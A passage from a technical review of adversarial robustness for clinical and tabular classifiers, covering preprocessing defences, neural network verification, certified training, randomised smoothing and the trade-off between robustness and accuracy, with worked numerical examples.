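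Le and colleagues also ran two harder tests on the residual network and XGBoost. The first was an FGSM attack limited to valid ranges and to features an attacker can control. The second was an adaptive PGD attack on the whole defence, which used a differentiable approximation for the network and transferred or black-box attacks for XGBoost. The network was about as accurate as under the standard attacks, and XGBoost's accuracy stayed at about 77% on the device data and 54% to 55% on the web data.

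This is encouraging for the residual network's combined defence, but adversarial training alone may explain the result. XGBoost's stability is less impressive because the defended model had almost stopped recognising several types of traffic in the device data.

### Projection on principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training rows vary most. A projection defence keeps the part of each row that lies along the first few directions and discards the rest. Unlike median smoothing, it makes sense for tables because it uses the correlations between columns and doesn't depend on column order.

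Radius and perimeter are closely correlated in the Wisconsin data. If the developer keeps only their shared direction, the projection replaces both standardised values with their average. This removes an attack that raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount, but it does not change an attack that raises both equally.

How much projection helps depends on the model. Suppose a linear model gives radius a weight of 3 and perimeter a weight of −2, so an attacker can shift the score by up to 5ε. After projection, each feature has an effective weight of 0.5, and the largest possible shift is ε. This reduction holds even if the attacker knows about the projection. But if the weights are 3 and 2, each becomes 2.5 and the largest shift is still 5ε.

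Projection can also discard diagnostic information. A nucleus with a long perimeter for its radius has an irregular outline, and averaging the two measurements hides this. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, regardless of how well they separate ill from healthy patients.

### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

A denoising autoencoder is a second network that learns to turn corrupted rows back into the originals. It often has a narrow middle layer, which forces it to learn how the features are usually related. At prediction time, the classifier receives the reconstruction instead of the recorded row. For example, if an attack has raised only a patient's minimum heart rate, the autoencoder may pull it back towards a value that fits the mean and maximum heart rates.

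An autoencoder can look excellent when tested against attackers who ignore it. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (2018) reports that denoising raised a network's accuracy from 13.8% to 95.6% against an attacker with partial knowledge, and from 18.5% to 78.4% against a black-box attacker. These figures are averages over infinity-norm budgets from 0 to 0.5.

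An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a deeper network in which every step has a gradient, so an informed attacker can run standard PGD through both parts. *Feature Squeezing* raises this objection to MagNet, an autoencoder defence for images.

Results on tabular data are harder to interpret. *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* tested a neural intrusion detector whose accuracy ranged from 36% to 81% under six attacks. It reports that denoising increased accuracy by "approximately 83.85%". This can't mean percentage points, because adding that many to even the lowest accuracy would give more than 100%, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

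The clinical evidence comes mainly from images. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) used an autoencoder to protect networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. PGD lowered accuracy by up to 67%, but the autoencoder recovered at most 16%. The paper's literature review also describes a detector for electronic health records that looks for anomalies in the explanations of a model's predictions.

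In clinical data, an autoencoder trained on a few hundred patients learns what is typical of them. A patient with a rare disease may have an unusual but correct combination of values, which reconstruction could shift toward more typical ones. The resulting errors would barely change overall accuracy, so developers should check sensitivity for rare conditions separately.

### Added noise

Adding random noise to each row makes the exact input unpredictable, but it doesn't remove the attacker's change. In a linear model, zero-mean noise doesn't change the average score, so the attack shifts that average as far as it would without the noise.

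The noise also causes errors. For the earlier patient with a score of 1.0, noise of 0.5 standard deviations in each feature would turn the correct answer into a wrong one almost 10% of the time. Averaging many noisy predictions reduces these errors and, with the right procedure, can yield a proof of robustness.

Attackers can partly overcome randomised preprocessing by averaging over several of its possible settings. In *Feature Squeezing*, randomising the threshold between black and white lowered the adaptive attack's success on digit images from 68% to 17%. When the attack targeted three thresholds at once, its success rose to about 47%, although the images became more visibly distorted.

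### Clipping and rejecting impossible rows

Clipping replaces a value outside a plausible range with the nearest limit, so an oxygen saturation of 101% becomes 100%. Clipping has no effect on an attack that stays within the range, such as changing potassium from 4.1 to 4.3.

The system can also reject the whole row if it breaks a feature constraint. This would catch the impossible patient that FGSM produced earlier. If the rules are correct, every accurately recorded patient passes, so the check doesn't reduce accuracy on those rows. The system can also recalculate derived columns itself, which prevents an attacker from changing them independently of the columns they're derived from.

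Many attacks already respect the rules used to reject infeasible rows. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 44 of 53 studies considered whether altered rows were feasible, and 28 enforced relations between features. Rejecting rows that break the rules leaves these attackers fewer rows to use, but it doesn't make the network more robust on those rows.

Developers can deliberately add constraints. Simonetto and colleagues proposed adding yes/no columns that combine pairs of existing features with XOR, which gives "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds. For example, a new column could record whether exactly one of potassium and creatinine is above its cut-off. An attacker who pushes potassium over its cut-off without updating this column produces an invalid row. An attacker who knows the formula can update the column, as CAPGD's repair step does, so the protection partly depends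 on keeping the formula secret.

Preprocessing defences have had little testing, and researchers who design attacks on tabular data rarely include them in their tests. Only 19 of the 53 studies reviewed tested their attacks against any defence, and 18 of those used adversarial training. The review excluded papers mainly about defences, so these counts understate the total amount of work on preprocessing.

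### Data-entry errors are an easier problem

Preprocessing works much better against honest mistakes than against attacks, because people who make honest mistakes aren't adapting their inputs to get past the checks. Many mistakes are also large. For example, someone might type potassium as 41 instead of 4.1, swap the two blood-pressure readings, or enter creatinine in µmol/L where the form expects mg/dL, which makes the value about 88 times too high. A range check or a simple comparison between columns catches each of these errors.

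Rejecting an implausible value is usually safer than clipping it. If the system clips a potassium of 41 to a plausible maximum of 8, the network still receives a value that indicates a medical emergency. If the system rejects the 41 instead, someone can look up the correct value.

Catching subtler errors requires a statistical detector, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose 1% of 10,000 rows contain an error, and a detector catches 85% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the correct rows, similar to the rates *Feature Squeezing* reports for photographs. It would flag 85 faulty rows and 495 correct ones, so about one alarm in seven would be real. If only 0.1% of rows were faulty, about one alarm in 60 would be real.

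The two uses also need different tests. To test for data-entry errors, a hospital can take mistakes from its own records and count how many the checks catch, along with how many correct rows they flag. To test against an informed attacker, the developer has to attack the preprocessing and the network together, using knowledge of the bin edges, projection or autoencoder.

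## What robustness can be proved for a small network, and at what cost?

When an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, as happened to several of the preprocessing defences. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every change within the budget, including those no attacker has tried.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a finished network's class for one patient's row stays the same throughout the permitted box. This takes computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy, because the verifier doesn't change the network's weights. Certified training does change the weights, so that proofs succeed more often, and it usually makes the network less accurate.

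### Bounding the score of a two-unit network

Take a network with two standardised features and two hidden units:

score = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) − 1.

A patient with values (1.0, 0.2) has a score of 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.0, so the network predicts "ill". With ε = 0.3, an attacker can set x₁ anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ anywhere between −0.1 and 0.5.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each layer from those at the layer before. The input to the first unit is at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the input to the second is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2. A negative score would mean "healthy", so interval bounds cannot prove here that the prediction stays the same.

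The bound is too pessimistic because it uses two values of x₂ at once. The first unit reaches its minimum at x₂ = −0.1 and the second at x₂ = 0.5, but no row can have both values. The inputs to both units stay positive throughout the box, so both units stay active and x₂ cancels, leaving a score of 2x₁ − 1. This is at least 0.4, so the prediction is robust.

Cutting the box in two also fixes the interval bound. If x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.2, the first unit is at least 0.6 and the second at least 0.5. If x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.5, the bounds are 0.9 and 0.2. The score is at least 0.1 in both halves.

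A Lipschitz bound instead limits how fast the score can change. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change, then multiplies the layers' factors to get the bound. ReLU never stretches a change, so it can be left out. Here each of the two layers has a factor of at most √2, so the score changes by at most twice the Euclidean distance moved. A corner of the box is 0.42 away, so the score stays above 0.15.

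| Method | Lowest score it can guarantee at ε = 0.3 | Largest ε it can prove safe |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| Lipschitz bound | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Exact | 0.4 | 0.50 |

### When units can switch on or off

The exact calculation was easy because neither unit's input could change sign within the box. A unit whose input can change sign is called unstable. A second patient, with values (0.2, 0.0), has a score of −0.6, which means "healthy". With ε = 0.25, the input to each unit ranges from −0.3 to 0.7, so both are unstable. Interval bounds put the highest possible score at 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. Because this is positive, the bounds again fail to prove that every row in the box is classified as "healthy".

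Linear relaxation bounds each unstable unit's ReLU between straight lines. If the unit's input z ranges from l to u, its output is never above the line that joins (l, 0) to (u, u), and never below any line through the origin with slope from 0 to 1. Here the upper line is 0.7z + 0.21. Adding the upper lines for the two units cancels x₂, so the score is at most 1.4x₁ − 0.58. The highest x₁ in the box is 0.45, which gives a bound of 0.05, much tighter than 0.4 but still above zero.

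Branch and bound settles the question by considering an unstable unit's on and off states separately. Splitting on the first unit is not enough, because the bound is still 0.05 when that unit is on. Splitting on the second unit too leaves three cases:

- If the first unit is off, the score is at most 0.7 − 1 = −0.3.
- If the first is on and the second is off, the score is again at most −0.3.
- If both are on, the score is 2x₁ − 1, which is at most −0.1.

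All three are below zero, so no permitted change can make the network call this patient ill.

Mixed-integer programming gives the same cases to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable unit gets a variable a that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 1 forces h = z, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. The solver then searches for the row with the worst score. Tjeng and colleagues used this method on their digit classifier, and for every test image they either proved the classifier robust or found an adversarial example.

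Given enough time, branch and bound and mixed-integer programming either prove that a prediction is safe or find a perturbed row that changes it, whereas interval bounds and relaxation may be inconclusive.

### Why exact answers are affordable for small networks

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) note in *NNV3* that the computation needed for exact analysis can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units. Twenty unstable units allow up to about a million on/off combinations, and 60 allow up to about 10¹⁸. A small network has fewer units that can be unstable, and a small perturbation budget leaves most of them stable.

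Having few inputs limits the combinations further, because many of them can't occur for any row. Each unit in the first hidden layer cuts the input space along a plane, and n planes in d dimensions make at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i planes from n. Scholten's network has five inputs and 64 units in its first layer, which gives at most 8.3 million regions. Without the limit there could be 2⁶⁴, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹. With 30 inputs, the formula allows 6.5 × 10¹⁸, so the number of inputs no longer helps much and the proof depends on a small box.

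With few inputs, it is also practical to split the box itself, as in the first example. Splitting each feature's range into four gives 1,024 pieces with five features but about 10¹⁸ with 30.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it has 45 networks, each with five inputs for the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLU units in six layers and five possible turn advisories as outputs. The first attempts to verify ten safety properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition has 186 problems built from those properties and allows each verifier 116 seconds per problem.

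Another set of problems in the competition more closely resembles the Wisconsin table. Its networks classify sentences, each represented by 30 numbers, using one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, and the time limit is 20 seconds per problem. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, which also includes image networks with millions of weights. The verifier adjusts the slopes of the relaxation lines to tighten the bounds, then uses branch and bound, and can switch to mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

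With 96 hidden units, Scholten's network is smaller than either of these designs. Exact certified accuracy for a few hundred patients should therefore be feasible to compute, at least for perturbation budgets of a few tenths of a standard deviation. At one standard deviation, many more units would be unstable and the proofs could become slow.

A verifier can check properties other than robustness. Tumlin and colleagues use a tool to test whether credit and loan decisions stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. A hospital could similarly test whether a predicted risk ever falls as creatinine rises.

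### Training a network to be checkable

A verifier may find that an ordinary network has few robust predictions, or run out of time before it can prove them robust. Certified training addresses both problems by including a robustness bound in the loss. Interval-bound training computes the worst score that interval bounds allow for each training row and minimises the loss at that score.

For the first patient, the loss is 0.31 at the actual score of 1.0 and 0.51 at the true worst score of 0.4. Interval-bound training uses the loss at the bound of −0.2, which is 0.80, so it penalises the network for a score that no attack can produce.

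One way to lower this loss is to replace the network with 2·relu(x₁) − 1. The new network gives the same score as the original for every row in the first patient's box, and interval bounds now give the true minimum of 0.4. But the new network ignores x₂. When x₁ is positive, the original score rises once x₂ moves further from zero than x₁, in either direction. A model may need this kind of response for potassium, which is dangerous when either high or low. Interval-bound training can therefore remove a useful response that did not reduce the patient's robustness.

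Developers usually soften the restriction by starting with a budget of zero and raising it gradually, or by combining the ordinary loss with the interval-bound loss. With either method, they still have to tune the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

### How much accuracy certified training costs

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared several kinds of certified training with adversarial training on three image datasets. They attacked all the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Each table cell gives the largest gap they report, in percentage points, between adversarial training and the best certified method.

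| Images | Extra errors on clean images | Extra errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 25 | 15 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 35 | 20 |

The 6-point figure for digits applies to a Euclidean budget. Under the infinity norm, the best certified method made fewer errors under attack than adversarial training did.

On the photographs, certified training produced networks that were less accurate and easier to attack than those from adversarial training. Its advantage is that the robustness it produces can be proved. An adversarially trained network may be more robust, but a verifier may be unable to prove it.

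A smaller experiment by De Bartolomeis and colleagues is closer to tabular data. They drew 500 points with ten features from two spheres, one inside the other, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to separate them. The spheres were 20 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would withstand any change smaller than 10. Yet even when changes were limited to a size of 5 and a few fixed directions, certified training had an error rate up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training on clean data and up to 45 percentage points higher under attack.

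De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute this result to unstable units, for which the relaxation is loosest. Overlap between the classes can't explain it, because an accurate and robust boundary exists. Training can avoid the penalty from unstable units by keeping units always on or always off near the data, but the network is then linear there and can't follow the curve of a sphere. The gap widened as the budget grew and as the spheres moved closer together. Clinical classes often overlap, so the gap may be large on clinical data too.

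De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that training with the tightest relaxation worked best for Euclidean budgets and for small infinity-norm budgets, although earlier research had found that training with loose interval bounds often works better than with tighter relaxations.

Methods have improved since then, but the loss of accuracy on images is still large. Ladner and colleagues report results for recent networks trained on a combination of the interval-bound loss and the loss on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255 of the pixel range, one network had a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider network had 85.4% and 60.3%. Its lower certified accuracy may be partly because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the other network. If most of the unsettled images were safe, the wider network could be the more robust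 one. An exact verifier could probably settle nearly every case on a small tabular network.

### How much depends on the random seed

Certified accuracy can vary widely between networks that are equally accurate. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The networks in each group had different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. They used ordinary training and stopped it at a fixed accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, for up to five minutes per image.

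| Images and budget | Standard deviation of accuracy, points | Mean share certified, % | Standard deviation of share certified, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.006 | 0.057 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| Digits, 0.007 | 0.057 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| Digits, 0.008 | 0.057 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars, 0.0005 | 0.198 | 67.5 | 4.9 |
| Mars, 0.0009 | 0.198 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points. Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. Each paper's largest improvement was between 2 and 10 points, reported without confidence intervals. They conclude that many such improvements are unconvincing.

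That conclusion is probably too strong. The 11 papers propose methods for making networks more robust. Le and Cao's networks had no such training, and results may well vary less when training directly controls the bounds. Le and Cao also used budgets in a range where the share of certified images falls steeply, so a small shift in the decision boundary changes the result for many images. Some of the variation may also reflect how hard the networks are to verify, because an image counts as certified only if the proof finishes within five minutes.

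Choosing the best seed helps only if its advantage carries over to new cases. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared the number certified in each half. The correlations between the two counts were at least 0.97 for digits and ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 for the Mars pictures.

Small tabular networks with ordinary training may vary just as much, because many decision boundaries are equally accurate on a few hundred rows. A hospital that retrains a published model on its own patients can't assume the published certified accuracy still holds, and should verify the new network. If it trains several networks and keeps the best, it should use one set of patients to choose the network and another to measure the result it reports.

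### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a proof without analysing the weights, so it works for any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a row, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The noise in each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has probability p under this noise, no change with a Euclidean length below

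R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary, which is the easiest to fool of all classifiers that give the winning class a probability of p. For that classifier, moving the row a distance r toward the boundary lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by r/σ, and the vote ties when r = R. The earlier model with three weights has a flat boundary 0.66 from the patient. With σ = 0.5, it classifies about 90.5% of noisy copies correctly, so the formula gives R = 0.66, the same as the distance to the boundary.

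If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The guarantee also covers changes to every feature at once, but only up to R/√d in each, because the corners of the box of allowed changes must fit inside the ball of radius R. The guaranteed change per feature is 0.23 standard deviations with 8 features and 0.12 with 30, though the true limit may be higher.

The formula also works for other voting thresholds. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the radius for a threshold τ as σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). Suppose a hospital flags a patient when more than 20% of the noisy copies are classified as "ill". With σ = 0.5, a patient with 90% "ill" votes stays flagged under any change up to 1.06. By the same reasoning, a patient with 10% "ill" votes is sure to stay unflagged only under changes up to 0.22, compared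 with 0.64 under a majority vote. Lowering the threshold to catch more illness therefore makes false alarms easier to trigger.

In practice, nobody knows p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from random copies and uses a lower confidence limit. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, a 99.9% limit reduces the radius from 0.64 to roughly 0.55. Even if all 1,000 agree, the radius can't exceed about 1.2. Researchers typically use 100,000 copies, which raises that maximum to about 1.9. Running that many copies is slow for a large image network but takes little time for a network with a few thousand weights.

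The guarantee covers only the vote, so the hospital has to use the vote for every patient. The noise also makes patients who really differ harder to tell apart. A larger σ can certify larger changes, but it lowers p for patients near the boundary and may change their predicted class.

### Certified results on clinical and mixed tables

Certified results on clinical tables are scarce, and the clearest are for decision stumps rather than neural networks. A stump is a tree with a single split, which might give a score of 0.8 if creatinine is above 1.3 and 0.3 otherwise. Horváth, Müller and colleagues averaged many stumps and smoothed the result without random sampling in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022).

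This is possible because each stump uses only one feature and the noise in each feature is independent. The program first rounds each stump's output to a fine grid. It then works out the probability of each possible score from the stumps on one feature, and adds the other features one at a time to get the probability of every total score. The resulting p is exact, so the guarantee holds with certainty rather than 99.9% confidence.

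The table shows the percentage accuracy of stumps trained specifically for certification. The sum norm is the total of the absolute changes to all the features.

| Data, norm and radius | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, smoothed | Certified, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, sum, 1.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 83.9 |
| Breast cancer, Euclidean, 0.7 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Diabetes, sum, 0.05 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 72.1 |
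| Diabetes, Euclidean, 0.05 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 71.4 |

The breast cancer percentages fit a test set of 137 patients, which suggests the data came from the older Wisconsin table with nine graded features. The diabetes percentages fit 154 patients. Smoothing did not reduce accuracy on either table. With smoothing, the network classified one more patient correctly on breast cancer and up to eight more on diabetes. These gains could be chance, although noise in training can also reduce overfitting.

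The protection is much weaker on the diabetes data. Even at one-fourteenth of the radius used for breast cancer, 13 correctly classified patients had no certificate under the Euclidean norm. The classes overlap more in the diabetes data, so more patients lie close to the decision boundary.

The stumps needed to be trained for the noise. In a separate test on the breast cancer data with σ = 1, stumps trained without noise were 26.3% accurate after smoothing, with no attack. Stumps trained with a method designed for the noise were 100% accurate, and their certified accuracy was 86.1% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 30.7% at 0.75.

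Clinical tables also contain categorical features, such as sex or type of admission, and adding normally distributed noise to these makes no sense. Horváth and colleagues added no noise to them and calculated the worst case directly. For each categorical feature, the program finds the most that switching it could lower the score. If the attacker may switch k features, the program adds up the k largest drops and subtracts the total from the score before computing the radius.

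They tested this on census data, where the task is to predict income, and on a credit table with seven categorical features. The figures are balanced certified accuracies, the average of the certified accuracies for the two classes, in percent. The top value in each "no numerical change" column is clean accuracy.

| Categories the attacker may change | Census, no numerical change | Census, radius 0.5 | Census, radius 1.0 | Credit, no numerical change | Credit, radius 0.5 | Credit, radius 1.0 |
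|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 74.1 | 67.3 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 34.3 | 52.7 | 41.7 | 37.1 |
| 2 | 51.4 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 29.3 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

A model that gives everyone the same answer has a balanced certified accuracy of 50% at any radius. By that standard, the guarantees are useful when an attacker can change only numerical features, but nearly useless once the attacker can switch two categories. On the credit table, one switch is almost enough to make them useless. Including categorical features makes a model harder to fool through its numerical features. Without them, the census model's certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was only 14.5%.

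Delattre and colleagues developed a hybrid certificate for categorical and numerical features. It randomly replaces some categories and adds Gaussian noise to the numbers, so it can certify any classifier, including a neural network. Separate certificates for the two kinds of feature would not be enough, because an attacker could use part of the margin by switching a category and the rest by shifting a number.

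The hybrid certificate compares how likely each noisy row is under the attacker's version and under the original. The worst possible classifier is right only on the rows with the lowest ratio of the first likelihood to the second, up to a cutoff at which its probability of being right on the original equals p. The normal noise makes this ratio vary smoothly, so a program can find the cutoff with a one-dimensional search. It repeats the search for every set of category changes the attacker could make, skipping sets that are equivalent by symmetry, and keeps the worst result.

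As a basic check, Delattre and colleagues applied this to a linear SVM on the census data, with standardised numerical features. When the attacker could change only the numerical features, more than 30% of cases were certifiably correct at a Euclidean radius of 1.9. When the attacker could also switch two categories, no case was certified beyond a radius of 0.75.

### What a certificate leaves out

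A certificate applies to one norm and one radius. The Euclidean radius of 0.64 from the smoothing example covers a change of up to 0.64 standard deviations in a single laboratory value, but only 0.12 in each value if all 30 change equally. It does not cover a misplaced decimal point, which can move a value by many standard deviations.

A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify all of its predictions to a radius of 0.34, including the wrong ones. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but computing it requires known labels, and for a new patient a hospital has only the prediction and its radius.

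Cullen and colleagues further argue that a certificate can't show whether someone has already altered a row, since altered rows can have certificates too. This is true in general, but a certificate still helps if the alteration is known to be small. If the recorded row has a certified radius of 0.5 and lies within 0.5 of the true row, the model would have given the true row the same class. Certificates are therefore useful for measurement error, which often has a known size, and less useful against an attacker whose limits must be guessed. Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can use certificates to rule out places to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

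A certificate that ignores constraints between features can be too strict or too lenient. The permitted box may contain impossible rows, such as one whose lowest heart rate is above its mean. If only those rows change the class, the verifier rejects a prediction that should be certified. A box can also leave out realistic changes. If the highest heart rate rises by 5 beats and the lowest falls by 5, the difference between them rises by 10, which may exceed the limit for that column. An exact verifier can avoid both errors if the developer adds the constraints to the mathematical problem and defines derived columns by their formulas. The competition's older format for stating such problems couldn't express linear constraints between features, but the version released in 2026 can.

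Finally, the verifier may be wrong. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and another verifier had 955. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for checking counterexamples because the numerical tolerance in earlier years could let both "safe" and "unsafe" count as correct for the same problem.

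Software bugs can do more damage than rounding. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in a published certifier that uses Lipschitz bounds. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left its predictions the same. The certifier then certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to a Euclidean change of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. Their replacement uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of its code, although some rounding problems remain in the network's own calculations.

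Developers can catch errors this large by attacking every certified row with PGD, using the same norm and radius. If any attack is confirmed to succeed, the certifier is wrong.

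## Why can robustness cost accuracy, and when does it not?

Defences against adversarial changes have lowered clean accuracy by between zero and tens of percentage points. Such a loss can have four causes. The features that best predict the outcome may be the ones an attacker can most easily manipulate. An accurate and robust rule may exist, but there may be too few training rows to learn it. The network may be unable to represent that rule, or training may produce a different one. Finally, the attack budget may allow changes large enough to alter the correct answer.

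If a hospital had unlimited patient data, a perfect training method and a sensible perturbation budget, only the first cause would remain. A developer can at least try to fix the others.

### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, split the robust error of any classifier into two parts:

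robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

Ordinary errors happen without an attack, and boundary errors are correct predictions that a permitted change can reverse.

A boundary error lowers robust accuracy, but it is not in itself an accuracy cost. A cost arises only when the rule with the lowest total differs from the rule with the lowest ordinary error. Suppose ill and healthy patients differ in a single feature, with equally wide bell curves and equally many patients in each class. The best cutoff is then the midpoint, with or without an attacker, as long as the attacker can't move a typical patient past it. Patients near the midpoint are vulnerable, but moving the cutoff would only make things worse. (With unequal class sizes, the two best cutoffs can differ.)

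Zhang, Xing and colleagues also constructed an extreme case in which the two rules differ completely. One feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true class alternates in stripes of width ε. A rule that follows the stripes makes no ordinary errors, but an attack can move any patient into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A rule that calls everyone ill is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase its error. The data contain no noise, and adding more rows would not change these error rates.

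### Two features in conflict

A less artificial example needs only two features. Ill and healthy patients are equally common, and the features vary independently within each class.

| Feature | Mean, ill | Mean, healthy | Standard deviation within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

B predicts the class better than A because its class means are four standard deviations apart and A's are two. The attacker can move each feature by up to ε = 0.25.

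The most accurate linear rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 20 for B. An ill patient's score averages 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, with a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. Clean accuracy is Φ(5/2.24) = 98.7%, where Φ is the normal distribution function. The attack lowers the score by 0.25 × (1 + 20) = 5.25, which is more than the average score, so robust accuracy drops to 45.5%. Using A alone gives 84.1% clean accuracy and 77.3% robust accuracy.

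Other weights on B give results in between:

| Weight on B (weight on A is 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | 45.5% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 57.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 77.3% |

No linear rule exceeds 77.3% robust accuracy. The attacker can move B by 0.25, but B's mean is only 0.2 from the midpoint, so any weight on B helps the attacker more than it helps the model.

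As the weight on B falls, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a much larger loss of clean accuracy. Reducing the weight from 20 to 10 lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.5 points. Reducing it from 2 to 0 lowers clean accuracy by 7.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 3.5 points. A developer who wants some protection may therefore do much better to reduce the weight only partway than to pursue the highest robust accuracy.

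The most accurate rule has an ordinary error of 1.3% and a boundary error of 53.2%, while using A alone gives 15.9% and 6.8%. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) derives the same pattern for a family of models. In those models, the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features that are also useful.

### Changing only the budget

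B looks fragile because the budget allows the same raw change in both features. Across all patients, the standard deviation is 1.41 for A and 0.22 for B, so a change of 0.25 is 0.18 standard deviations of A but 1.1 of B.

Suppose the attacker can instead move each feature by a quarter of its overall standard deviation, which is 0.35 for A and 0.056 for B. B alone scores 97.7% clean and about 92.5% under attack. The most accurate rule scores 94.3% under attack, and the best linear defence would add less than 0.02 points. Accuracy and robustness now barely conflict, although the patients and features are the same.

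Blood pH shows why giving every feature the same raw perturbation budget makes little sense in medicine. A change of 0.25 is trivial for a temperature in degrees, but a drop of 0.25 takes blood pH from a normal 7.40 to 7.15, which is severe acidosis. A model that ignored such a change would be dangerous. This is an extreme form of the problem Kuelbs and colleagues had when a large training radius made their network predict the majority class for everyone.

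Standardising the features doesn't determine whether the conflict is real, though. If a patient reported B and could easily misstate it by 0.25, the larger budget would be realistic and the conflict would be real.

### A conflict that no classifier can avoid

The two-feature calculation covers linear rules. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data in which every possible classifier faces a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

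Their data have one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the true class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is a small distance η from zero, on the side of the true class. A single weak feature predicts the class poorly, but the sign of the average of all d matches it with probability Φ(η√d), which exceeds 99% when η is 3/√d.

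An attacker who moves every weak feature by 2η turns its mean from η into −η. The average now points to the wrong class more than 99% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The factor of 19 comes from the strong feature, which is right 95 times for every 5 times it is wrong. To score above 95%, a classifier must follow the weak features in some cases where they disagree with the strong one. After the attack, a patient whose strong feature is right looks just like a patient of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gives both the same label, and patients whose strong feature is right are 19 times as common.

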